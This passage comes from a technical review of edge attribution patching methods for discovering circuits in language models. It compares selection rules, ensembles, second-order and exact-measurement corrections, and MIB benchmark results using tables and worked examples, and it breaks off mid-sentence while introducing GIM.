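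The positive–negative ratio sets the share of the circuit reserved for edges with positive scores. For a circuit of 1,000 edges and a ratio of 0.6, the program takes the 600 edges with the most positive scores, then fills the other 400 places with the remaining edges that have the largest absolute scores.

Integer linear programming replaces the greedy search. A solver chooses at most n edges to maximize their total score, while requiring every node to have both a parent and a child. With n = 4 in the example above, it would choose B→L as the last edge instead of A→L, which pruning removes.

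The next table gives public test set results for the combinations that Nikankin and colleagues chose for each measure. They used integer programming with the ratio for CMD and integer programming with the bootstrap filter for CPR.

| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, new rule | CPR, greedy | CPR, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.031 | 0.029 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
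| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.066 | 0.076 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.185 | 0.182 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.088 | 0.091 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

Each combination improved four of the six results and worsened two. The gains in CMD are at most 0.003, while the greedy baseline's CMD changes by 0.004 to 0.044 between the validation and test examples. These gains are too small to show that the new rule is better.

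The evidence is strongest for the bootstrap filter. Used alone on the validation sets, it raised CPR in all six cases, by about 6% overall. But it made CMD much worse in some of them, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285 on IOI in Qwen-2.5. The ratio alone nearly halved CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, from 0.041 to 0.022, but with integer programming, CMD was 0.037 with or without the ratio.

Integer programming was much better than the greedy search at maximising the total score, yet its circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. The objective is also flawed because it sums separate scores and so ignores how edges interact. It depends on the sizes of the scores, whereas top-n and greedy selection use only their order, so a solver can exploit errors in size that don't affect the simpler methods. Integer programming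 also scales poorly to models with many edges.

*CIRCUS* (2026) uses a related stability test on a different kind of attribution graph. It varies the thresholds for keeping nodes and edges, rather than resampling the data, and scores each edge by how often it is kept. With EAP scores, this test can add information only if something besides the cut-off on a single list changes, because a higher-ranked edge on that list is otherwise always kept at least as often as a lower-ranked one.

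### Combining several scores

A second team combined methods instead of changing the selection rule. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried three versions:

- The parallel version averages each edge's scores from EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. The team also tried weighted averages, maximums and minimums, but the plain mean worked best.
- The sequential version uses EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a method that Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024. Edge pruning gives every edge an adjustable mask and trains the masks to keep the model's output unchanged while switching off most edges.
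- The hybrid version averages the three EAP scores with the result of the sequential version.

These are the results on the private test set:

| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 small | CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Parallel | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Sequential | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
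| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The parallel version's average CPR is the same as the baseline's because a large loss on multiple choice offsets the gains on IOI, although Mondorf and colleagues describe its improvements as consistent. The hybrid version raised average CPR by 15% and left CMD unchanged, so its circuits performed the tasks better without matching the model more closely. The tuning may have contributed, since the team chose the settings for edge pruning by minimising CMD minus CPR. With CPR near 2 and CMD near 0.03, that choice would depend mostly on CPR.

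In *IPE*, the third team (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) introduced Isolating Path Effects (IPE). The method measures the effect of whole paths from the embeddings to the logits, so every path it finds is connected from the start. It then scores each edge by adding up the scores of the paths that contain it. With counterfactual prompts, IPE reached a CPR of 2.24 on IOI in GPT-2 small but only 0.35 in Qwen-2.5, which has more layers and therefore many more possible paths. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few of these paths.

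Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is the clear winner, because the best one depends on the measure. The competition also did not compare running times, which disadvantages the EAP methods, since their main strength is speed.

### EAP as a first filter

One can use EAP scores to discard most edges, then run a slower method on the rest to choose the final circuit. Syed and colleagues recommended this in 2023 after finding that EAP followed by ACDC recovered the Docstring circuit better than EAP alone. If EAP kept 2,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, ACDC would need about one sixteenth of the usual forward passes.

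The Docstring result is weaker evidence than it seems. ACDC alone also beat EAP on this task, so the combination's improvement over EAP does not show that it beats ACDC. The researchers also varied the thresholds of both methods, which gave the combination more chances to produce a good result than EAP had with its single threshold.

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combined EAP with edge pruning. They used EAP with a low threshold to discard only edges with very small scores, then trained masks on the remaining edges. They tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small, with circuits containing about 6% of the edges, and measured accuracy as agreement with the circuit found by hand.

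| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not reported | 4 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
| EAP, then edge pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

The filter reduced the running time by 46% and had little effect on the quality of the circuit. The combination still took almost 400 times as long as EAP, and its logit difference was 0.29 higher.

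It also kept four heads that suppress the repeated name, some of which EAP alone dropped from small circuits. Gu and colleagues attribute these heads' low scores to their working together, which leaves each with little effect by itself. This is a good reason for a loose filter, because the second stage cannot recover an edge that the first has removed. The sequential version by Mondorf and colleagues avoids this risk because it uses the scores only as starting values, so training can bring back an edge that started with a low score. The evidence for the filter comes from only one task and one model, and Gu and colleagues did not tune its threshold.

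The second stage can also correct the scores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents GUIDED-AP, which patches a small sample of components exactly and adds the sample's median error to the estimates for all unmeasured components. It uses the remaining compute to check the largest estimates. On individual neurons in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time only to check the largest estimates.

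A more accurate score may not change the circuit much. Adding the same number to every unmeasured score doesn't change their signed order, so selection by signed score would change only through the components measured exactly. Their order by absolute value can change, as when adding 1 to scores of 3 and −4 makes them 4 and −3. According to the paper, low error in individual scores does not imply a faithful circuit.

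### How much of a gain comes from selection

Nikankin and colleagues provide the cleanest estimate because they kept the type of score fixed. On the test set, their chosen rules changed CPR by −3% to +11% and CMD by at most about 0.01.

Some gains from better scores are far too large for the selection rule to explain. In *MIB*, for example, replacing EAP with EAP-IG-inputs raised CPR on IOI sixfold in Qwen-2.5. On multiple choice, the same change raised CPR only from 1.49 to 1.64 in Gemma-2 and from 1.00 to 1.05 in Llama-3.1, and a different selection rule could produce gains of that size.

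Differences between implementations can be larger still. For EAP-IG with greedy selection on IOI, Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 2.49 in GPT-2 small and 5.62 in Gemma-2. The benchmark's figures are 1.85 and 3.20. Mondorf and colleagues could not precisely reproduce the baselines either. A 10% or even 30% lead in scores from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one scoring method is better. A fair comparison would run both methods in the same software, with the same selection rule and treatment of signs, and count the edges left after pruning.

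## How closely the scores match real patching effects

EAP-IG usually finds more faithful circuits than EAP, but its scores are hardly any closer to the exact effects of patching. A method can improve faithfulness without improving the accuracy of its scores because faithfulness is measured on a whole set of edges at once, while accuracy is measured by comparing each edge's score with the effect of patching that edge alone.

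### Correlation, error and rank

Hanna and colleagues compared both sets of scores with their exact patching results for GPT-2 small. They measured agreement in four ways:

- The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line relates the scores to the exact effects, was above 0.8 for EAP-IG on every task and always lower for EAP.
- The average error was generally slightly smaller for EAP-IG, but the gap between the methods was tiny compared with the errors themselves.
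- The Kendall correlation, which compares how two rankings order every pair of edges, was significantly higher for EAP.
- EAP-IG's top n edges overlapped more with the exact top n only up to about n = 50.

Neither method accurately estimates the patching effects of individual edges, as Syed and colleagues had already found for EAP on the Docstring task. A made-up example with six edges shows how all four results can be true at once.

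| | Exact effect | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Edge B | 6 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Edge C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Edge D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Edge E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Edge F | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total error | | 8.95 | 8.80 |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Kendall correlation | | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Overlap of top two | | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

EAP-IG makes both large effects 50% too large. This adds to its total error but barely changes its Pearson correlation, which is unaffected by a common scale factor. EAP has the higher Kendall correlation because it ranks the four small effects correctly, while EAP-IG reverses their order. But EAP scores edge B far too low, so a two-edge circuit built from its scores would contain the wrong edge.

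The small effects influence the Kendall correlation even more in a real model. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and in 94% of them neither edge is among the top 1,000.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG finds more faithful circuits because it scores the critical edges correctly. This fits the result on subject–verb agreement, where a single edge accounted for the difference. The explanation is less complete for circuits of several hundred edges, because EAP-IG's advantage in overlap ends at about 50 edges. A few large effects can also determine the Pearson correlation almost entirely, so a value above 0.8 is weak evidence that the scores are accurate for edges near a circuit's cut-off.

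Agreement also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with exact patching in two robot-control models. The Pearson correlation between the two methods was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 (not significantly different from zero) in π0.5.

### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang analyse the error by keeping one more term of the Taylor expansion. Let F be the metric as a function of the activation x that the patch changes, d the change, and g the gradient at the clean value. Then

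F(x + d) − F(x) = g · d + ½ d · Hd + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with x. The second term is half the curvature in the direction of the patch. The remainder is at most L|d|³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes along the patch. For small patches, most of the error comes from the curvature term.

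If the metric is quadratic, the Hessian is constant and the remainder is zero. Take

F(x, y) = 5x − x² + xy

with a clean value of (2, 1) and a corrupted value of (0, 0). The metric falls from 8 to 0, so the exact effect is −8. The gradient is (5 − 2x + y, x), which is (2, 2) at the clean value, and the change is d = (−2, −1). The first-order estimate is

(2 × −2) + (2 × −1) = −6

The correction does not require the whole Hessian, which would have about 590,000 entries for one 768-number vector in GPT-2 small. The program instead takes the dot product of the gradient and d, here −10 + 3x − 2y, and differentiates it again. The result is (3, −2), which equals Hd, the Hessian-vector product. Half of its dot product with d is

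½ × [(−2 × 3) + (−1 × −2)] = −2

and adding this to −6 gives the exact effect of −8.

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to decide which estimates to trust. Their reliability score is the size of this term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, here 2/6 = 0.33. Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. In Pythia-410M, 89% of the heads and neurons with errors above 50% scored above 0.3. But so did 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had such a large error. The score was much better at identifying errors when the components with the smallest changes or effects were excluded.

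### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the network downstream responds to a patch, not from the patched component's non-linearity. For MLP neurons in three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the activation function alone gave errors above 750%.

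This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because Zhang and Wang's local correction leaves out a factor. By the chain rule, a neuron's local contribution to the metric's curvature is the second derivative of its activation function multiplied by the metric's slope with respect to the neuron's output. Their correction omits that slope, which differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so a low correlation would be unsurprising even if all the curvature were local.

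By their own figures, however, most of the error for neurons in two Pythia models seems to be local, meaning that it comes from approximating the neuron's own activation function. Patching a neuron just before this function has the same exact effect as patching it just after, but only the estimate made before the function has to approximate it. The median error was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it in Pythia-410M, and 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B.

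The argument holds better for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch each head's output, after its softmax, so any error must arise downstream of the head. An edge score is probably more like the score of a neuron patched before its activation function, because patching an edge changes a node's input, and that change then passes through the node's softmax or MLP.

### Several corrections along one path

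A single correction is not enough if the curvature itself changes a lot during the patch. The earlier function 1 − e^(−5x) falls by 0.993 as x goes from 1 to 0. The slope at 1 gives an estimated fall of 0.034, and adding the curvature term raises it only to 0.118. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and applies the correction at the start of each:

estimate = sum over k = 1, …, K of [g(k) · d/K + ½ (d/K) · H(k)(d/K)]

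g(k) and H(k) are the gradient and Hessian at the start of step k. Five steps give 0.867, and the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

Averaging gradients at midpoints improves at the same rate as the multi-step correction and needs no second derivatives. In this example, five midpoints give 0.953 with half as many backward passes. For the same number of steps, the midpoint rule's error is, to leading order, a quarter of the multi-step correction's.

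Zhang and Wang compared their corrections with integrated gradients on attention heads. They interpolated one head's output at a time and kept the other heads clean, so this baseline differs from EAP-IG-inputs, which changes the whole prompt. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
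|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 (2 billion), factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion), IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

A single correction more than doubled the error on IOI in Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for a second-order estimate to be accurate. Five corrections take ten backward passes per head, the same as ten steps of integrated gradients. With these settings, the two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy on seven of nine tasks, and the corrections were more accurate on the other two.

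Zhang and Wang also claim better accuracy with 3.5 times less compute on IOI in Pythia-410M, where five corrections had an error of 18.0% and 35 steps of integrated gradients had an error of 18.5%. But integrated gradients had an error of only 17.3% with ten steps, so the claim depends on comparing against a baseline that the extra steps made worse.

That increase is a warning sign because, as Zhang and Wang point out, integrated gradients along one head's own path should converge to the head's exact effect. An error that stays near 18% with 35 steps suggests that the gradients and the exact measurements describe slightly different patches, or that there is some other mismatch. The paper does not explain the gap.

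### The price of a correction

A separate second-order correction for each component takes at least one extra backward pass, which uses about twice the compute of the single forward pass needed for exact patching. Integrated gradients along separate paths takes several forward and backward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take 25 days of GPU time per task for attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter model, but exact patching of the same heads would take far less.

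A faster version shifts all components together and computes every correction from a single Hessian-vector product. The corrections then include interactions between components that are absent when a patch changes only one. For example, if the metric is a × b and both factors fall from 1 to 0, patching a alone has an effect of −1, which attribution patching estimates correctly. The shared product adds a correction of ½, changing the estimate to −½.

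The corrections recovered more of the important heads. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, attribution patching found 70.1% of the top five heads, integrated gradients found 73.0%, and five corrections found 83.2%. On IOI, one correction raised the share of the top ten heads found from 80% to 90%, and the share of the top 15 from 93% to 100%. Attribution patching had missed head 11 in layer 4 from the top 15. The correction raised that head's estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, still well below the exact 0.765, and moved it from 27th place to 12th. The overall ranking barely changed, with a Kendall correlation of 0.568 before and 0.567 after.

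Zhang and Wang tested edge scores in one experiment, using six combinations of task and model from the *MIB* benchmark. In five of the six, five-step corrections beat EAP and EAP-IG-inputs on both of the benchmark's measures. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2, where EAP-IG-inputs scored 3.29 on CPR and the corrections scored 2.15.

These benchmark scores come from correcting each edge separately. The paper also reports that five-step corrections for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small took 4.5 seconds on 100 examples. Separate corrections could not finish in that time, so the timing must be for the faster version, and achieving the benchmark gains takes longer.

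### Learning the error from exact measurements

GUIDED-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, spends its extra compute on exact patching instead of second derivatives. On a single prompt, it measures 256 neurons per layer exactly:

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimated effects and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch 64 neurons, eight from each group, and record the error of each estimate.
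3. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error from step 2 to every estimate that remains unmeasured.

The median helps if most errors have the same sign. Suppose subtracting the estimates from five unmeasured effects gives −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, a total absolute error of 0.9. Adding the median, 0.2, to each estimate reduces the total to 0.5.

The sample must also represent the unmeasured neurons. Taking the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings.

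The next table compares the methods on IOI in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| One second-order correction, 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five second-order corrections, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
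| Integrated gradients, eight points, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons five times each took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. In a separate timing on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements.

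GUIDED-AP lowered the average error by 17–26% in Gemma-2 and by 11–24% in Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, compared with using the same running time only to check the largest estimates. However, the uncorrected estimates were already within 2% on this measure in Gemma-2, and both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects. GUIDED-AP therefore mostly improves the estimates of small effects, which matter least for choosing a circuit.

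Some of the shared error may come from rounding. Each exact effect is calculated by subtracting the same clean metric, so a rounding error in that number shifts all the effects equally. Recalculating the final readout of the reference measurements with 64-bit arithmetic shrank the reduction in Gemma-2 to 10–23%.

GUIDED-AP can also estimate each component's typical error from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, then used them to correct the heads' estimated average effects on 100 new prompts, where they made no exact measurements. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads.

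On IOI in Qwen2.5, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. It chooses which heads to measure on each prompt by the size of their estimates, so it may measure a head only on prompts where that head is unusually active. If a head's average error is 0.1 across all prompts but 0.3 on the measured ones, subtracting 0.3 leaves an error of −0.2. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice its size.

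Where the calibration helped, it became worthwhile only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts, so an analysis of 1,000 prompt pairs might not benefit. GUIDED-AP's tests, like most of Zhang and Wang's, were on neurons or heads, and nobody has yet shown that its corrections work for edges.

### Effects that do not add up

Even perfect scores for single edges would not determine the effect of patching many edges together. The quadratic example shows why. Suppose one edge carries the change in x into a node and another carries the change in y into the same node.

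| What is corrupted | Exact effect | EAP | With second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x only | −8 | −4 | −8 |
| y only | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum of the two single effects | −10 | −6 | −10 |
| Both together | −8 | −6 | −8 |

The correction makes both single scores exact, but their sum is still 2 away from the joint effect, just as the sum of the EAP scores was. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, show that for small changes the gap between the joint effect and the sum is approximately

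d₁ · Hd₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the changes the two edges bring. Here it is exactly 2. Zhang and Wang leave these cross terms out because they do not affect the ranking of single components and would take a number of Hessian-vector products that grows with the square of the number of components. But a circuit is a set of edges, and its faithfulness depends on them.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the general rule that a joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more components. They measured the interactions between the 26 heads of the manually discovered IOI circuit and the other 118 heads in GPT-2 small, using corrupted prompts with three different names.

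| Heads corrupted | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The two groups' separate effects add up to 6.19, but corrupting all the heads lowers the logit difference by only 3.68. The other heads help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name once it is corrupted, so corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.1.

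The joint effect of redundant heads can instead be larger than the sum of their single effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that disabling three of the heads that copy the name in IOI, together with their eight backups, changed the metric by 1.30, while the eleven single effects add up to 0.67. The effects of a random set of heads of the same size were roughly additive, so the error from adding single effects is largest where heads share a function.

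How much the interactions matter also depends on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of corrupting each one in a clean run, and again by the effect of restoring it in a corrupted run. The two rankings would agree if there were no interactions. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural, but 0.51 for IOI with three new names. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 on the same IOI task.

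Dhawan tested how many of the 604 connections in the fruit-fly vision model were needed to reproduce its behaviour when the rest were set to zero. Ranking the connections by their exact individual effects required a median of 320. Integrated gradients required the same number, and EAP required all 604. A better approximation than EAP could therefore match exact patching here without producing a small circuit.

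Some methods now score components in groups. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) averages a component's effect over sets in which it interacts with others. The number of possible sets grows exponentially, so the method learns which ones to try. Tan and colleagues train a graph neural network on small transformers with known circuits. The network can combine information from connected edges. On 16 test cases, its median AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a version that scored each edge without information from the others.

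## How faithful the circuits are in benchmark comparisons

Accurate edge scores do not guarantee a faithful circuit, so researchers also test the circuits that each method produces. In *MIB*, the widest comparison, EAP-IG-inputs was the strongest of the three EAP methods overall. A June 2026 study, however, found that EAP-IG's circuits could hardly do their task. The two studies measured different things, which helps reconcile their results.

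### How MIB scores a method

*MIB* tests circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). It uses IOI and three other tasks:

- Arithmetic asks for sums and differences of numbers with up to two digits, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?"
- Multiple choice states a fact, such as that a box is brown, and then asks for the box's colour with four lettered options. The prompt contains everything the model needs.
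- ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions from grade school, in an easy and a challenge set.

The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly. This leaves eleven model-task combinations, counting addition and subtraction as one. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training examples and 50 examples in each test set, so small differences on that task mean little.

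For each method, *MIB* builds circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges, and adds the full model as a tenth point. It then plots faithfulness against circuit size. CPR is the area under this curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and 1.

The circuit sizes are very unevenly spaced, so some affect the area far more than others. The next table shows each size's weight if the area is computed with the trapezoid rule, and the scores of three made-up methods. For simplicity, both measures use the same circuits.

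| Edges kept | Weight | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% (six circuits) | 0.074 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.400 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.250 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CPR** | | 0.98 | 1.93 | 0.93 |
| **CMD** | | 0.02 | 1.07 | 0.07 |

Method B has by far the best CPR because its larger circuits leave out edges that make the right answer less likely. Method A has the best CMD because its circuits behave most like the full model. Method C's circuits are useless when they contain at most 5% of the edges, yet its CMD is only 0.07.

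These weights also explain the scores of random circuits. If every circuit short of the full model fails, CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75. The benchmark reports exactly these figures for random scores on IOI in GPT-2 small, so a CPR near 0.25 means that a method's ranking was no better than random.

In *MIB*, circuits with 2% of the edges or fewer have a combined weight of only 0.034. Hanna and colleagues were looking for faithful circuits with 1–2% of the edges, but *MIB* mostly measures how well a ranking works when it keeps a fifth or half of the model.

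### Results for the three EAP methods

The table gives the scores on the public test set, all with corrupted prompts as the baseline.

| Task and model | CMD: EAP | CMD: IG-inputs | CMD: IG-activations | CPR: EAP | CPR: IG-inputs | CPR: IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
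| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
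| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 1.56 | 1.30 |

On CPR, EAP-IG-inputs beats plain EAP in all eleven rows. On CMD, it wins four rows, loses three and ties four. Its average CMD is slightly better, but only because of the row for IOI in Qwen-2.5. Without that row, plain EAP would have the better average, at 0.068 against 0.073. Averaging gradients therefore clearly helps to find circuits that do a task well, but the evidence that it brings circuits closer to the model's behaviour is much weaker.

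Input and activation interpolation differ most on ARC in Llama-3.1, where activation interpolation is far worse on both measures. Activation interpolation has the higher CPR only on ARC easy in Gemma-2. It also takes many times more compute, so there is little reason to prefer it for choosing circuits in models of this size.

The full model contributes 0.25 to the CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2, so the smaller circuits have an average faithfulness of almost 4. Relative to the corrupted run, they favour the right name about four times as strongly as the model does, so the high CPR does not indicate an unusually accurate circuit.

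### Exact patching, learned masks and node scores

*MIB* ran some slower methods on only three of the combinations, including exact patching of every edge and a method that learns a mask over the edges, much as edge pruning does. The table gives their CPR alongside the EAP methods and scores for whole nodes.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
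| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Learned masks | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Node scores, one gradient | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Node scores, averaged gradients | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The learned masks look mediocre on IOI only because CPR is higher for circuits that score above the full model. A method trained to match the model should have a CPR close to 1, and the *MIB* project page lists mask learning among the methods that do well on CMD.

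Node scores do badly partly because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size. A first-layer head in GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the total, so a circuit with 1% of the edges cannot include even one such head. Edge circuits can keep the few connections that matter and drop the rest. Edge scores generally do better, but on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, node scores with averaged gradients reach a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs.

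### Two cells worth a closer look

The methods differ most in the benchmark on IOI in Qwen-2.5, where exact patching has a CMD of 0.49, plain EAP 0.15, and the two integrated-gradient variants 0.01 and 0.02. On the same task in GPT-2 small, the methods nearly tie.

Plain EAP seems to have gone wrong in this cell because the signs of its edge scores were less informative than their sizes. Its CMD of 0.15, which depends on absolute scores, is far better than random, but its CPR of 0.26, which depends on signed scores, is no better than random.

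A single gradient can get the sign wrong. Suppose the metric is 3a − a², and a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The metric falls from 2 to 0, so the exact effect is −2. The slope at a = 2 is 3 − 4 = −1, so EAP's score is (0 − 2) × (−1) = +2. The size is right but the sign is wrong, so signed selection would put this helpful edge among the most harmful. Five-step EAP-IG averages slopes of 2.2, 1.4, 0.6, −0.2 and −1 to get 0.6, which gives a score of (0 − 2) × 0.6 = −1.2, with the correct sign. Nobody has checked whether errors of this kind explain the result in Qwen-2.5.

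Exact patching's result is harder to explain, because the method has no approximation error. The smaller number of examples used for it may matter more than redundancy in the model. Qwen-2.5 has about 180,000 edges by the count used for GPT-2 small, so most single effects are tiny and easily lost in noise. Patching one edge at a time also misses backup components, but this alone is unlikely to explain the result. GPT-2 small has well-documented backup heads on IOI, yet exact patching has the highest CPR in the table there. EAP-IG-activations also leaves most of the model clean, yet it has the best CMD in Qwen-2.5.

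The other telling result is how well each method recovers the edges of *MIB*'s small transformer with a known IOI circuit.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |

Activation interpolation performs best in this comparison, although input interpolation produces better circuits in most of the larger models. This ranking makes sense in principle, because changing one component while keeping the rest clean is a natural way to detect edges with a causal role.

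That reading is less convincing because exact patching did worse than random scores on the same model. Random scores should average 0.5 but got 0.44, which suggests how far chance can move a result on a single small network. The difference between 0.71 and 0.73 is therefore negligible. Activation interpolation leads by more, but its lead needs confirming on other models with known circuits.

### Where EAP-IG stands now

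Several entries in the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition improved on EAP-IG's scores, mostly by building on EAP-IG itself. The hybrid ensemble from Mondorf and colleagues had the best CPR among the entries. The edge-selection entry from Nikankin and colleagues did well on CMD except on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where it scored 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

The margins in the competition's summary are slightly unreliable. Arad and colleagues label all the results as coming from the private test set, but the figures for the older methods match those from the public set. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, for example, the summary lists EAP-IG-inputs at 1.63 and the hybrid at 1.88. Mondorf and colleagues measured EAP-IG-inputs at 1.73 on the private set, which cuts the hybrid's lead from 0.25 to 0.15.

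A stronger challenger changes the backward pass instead of adding steps. Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), the method that Edin and colleagues developed to deal with attention self-repair, uses the EAP formula with three alterations to the gradient:

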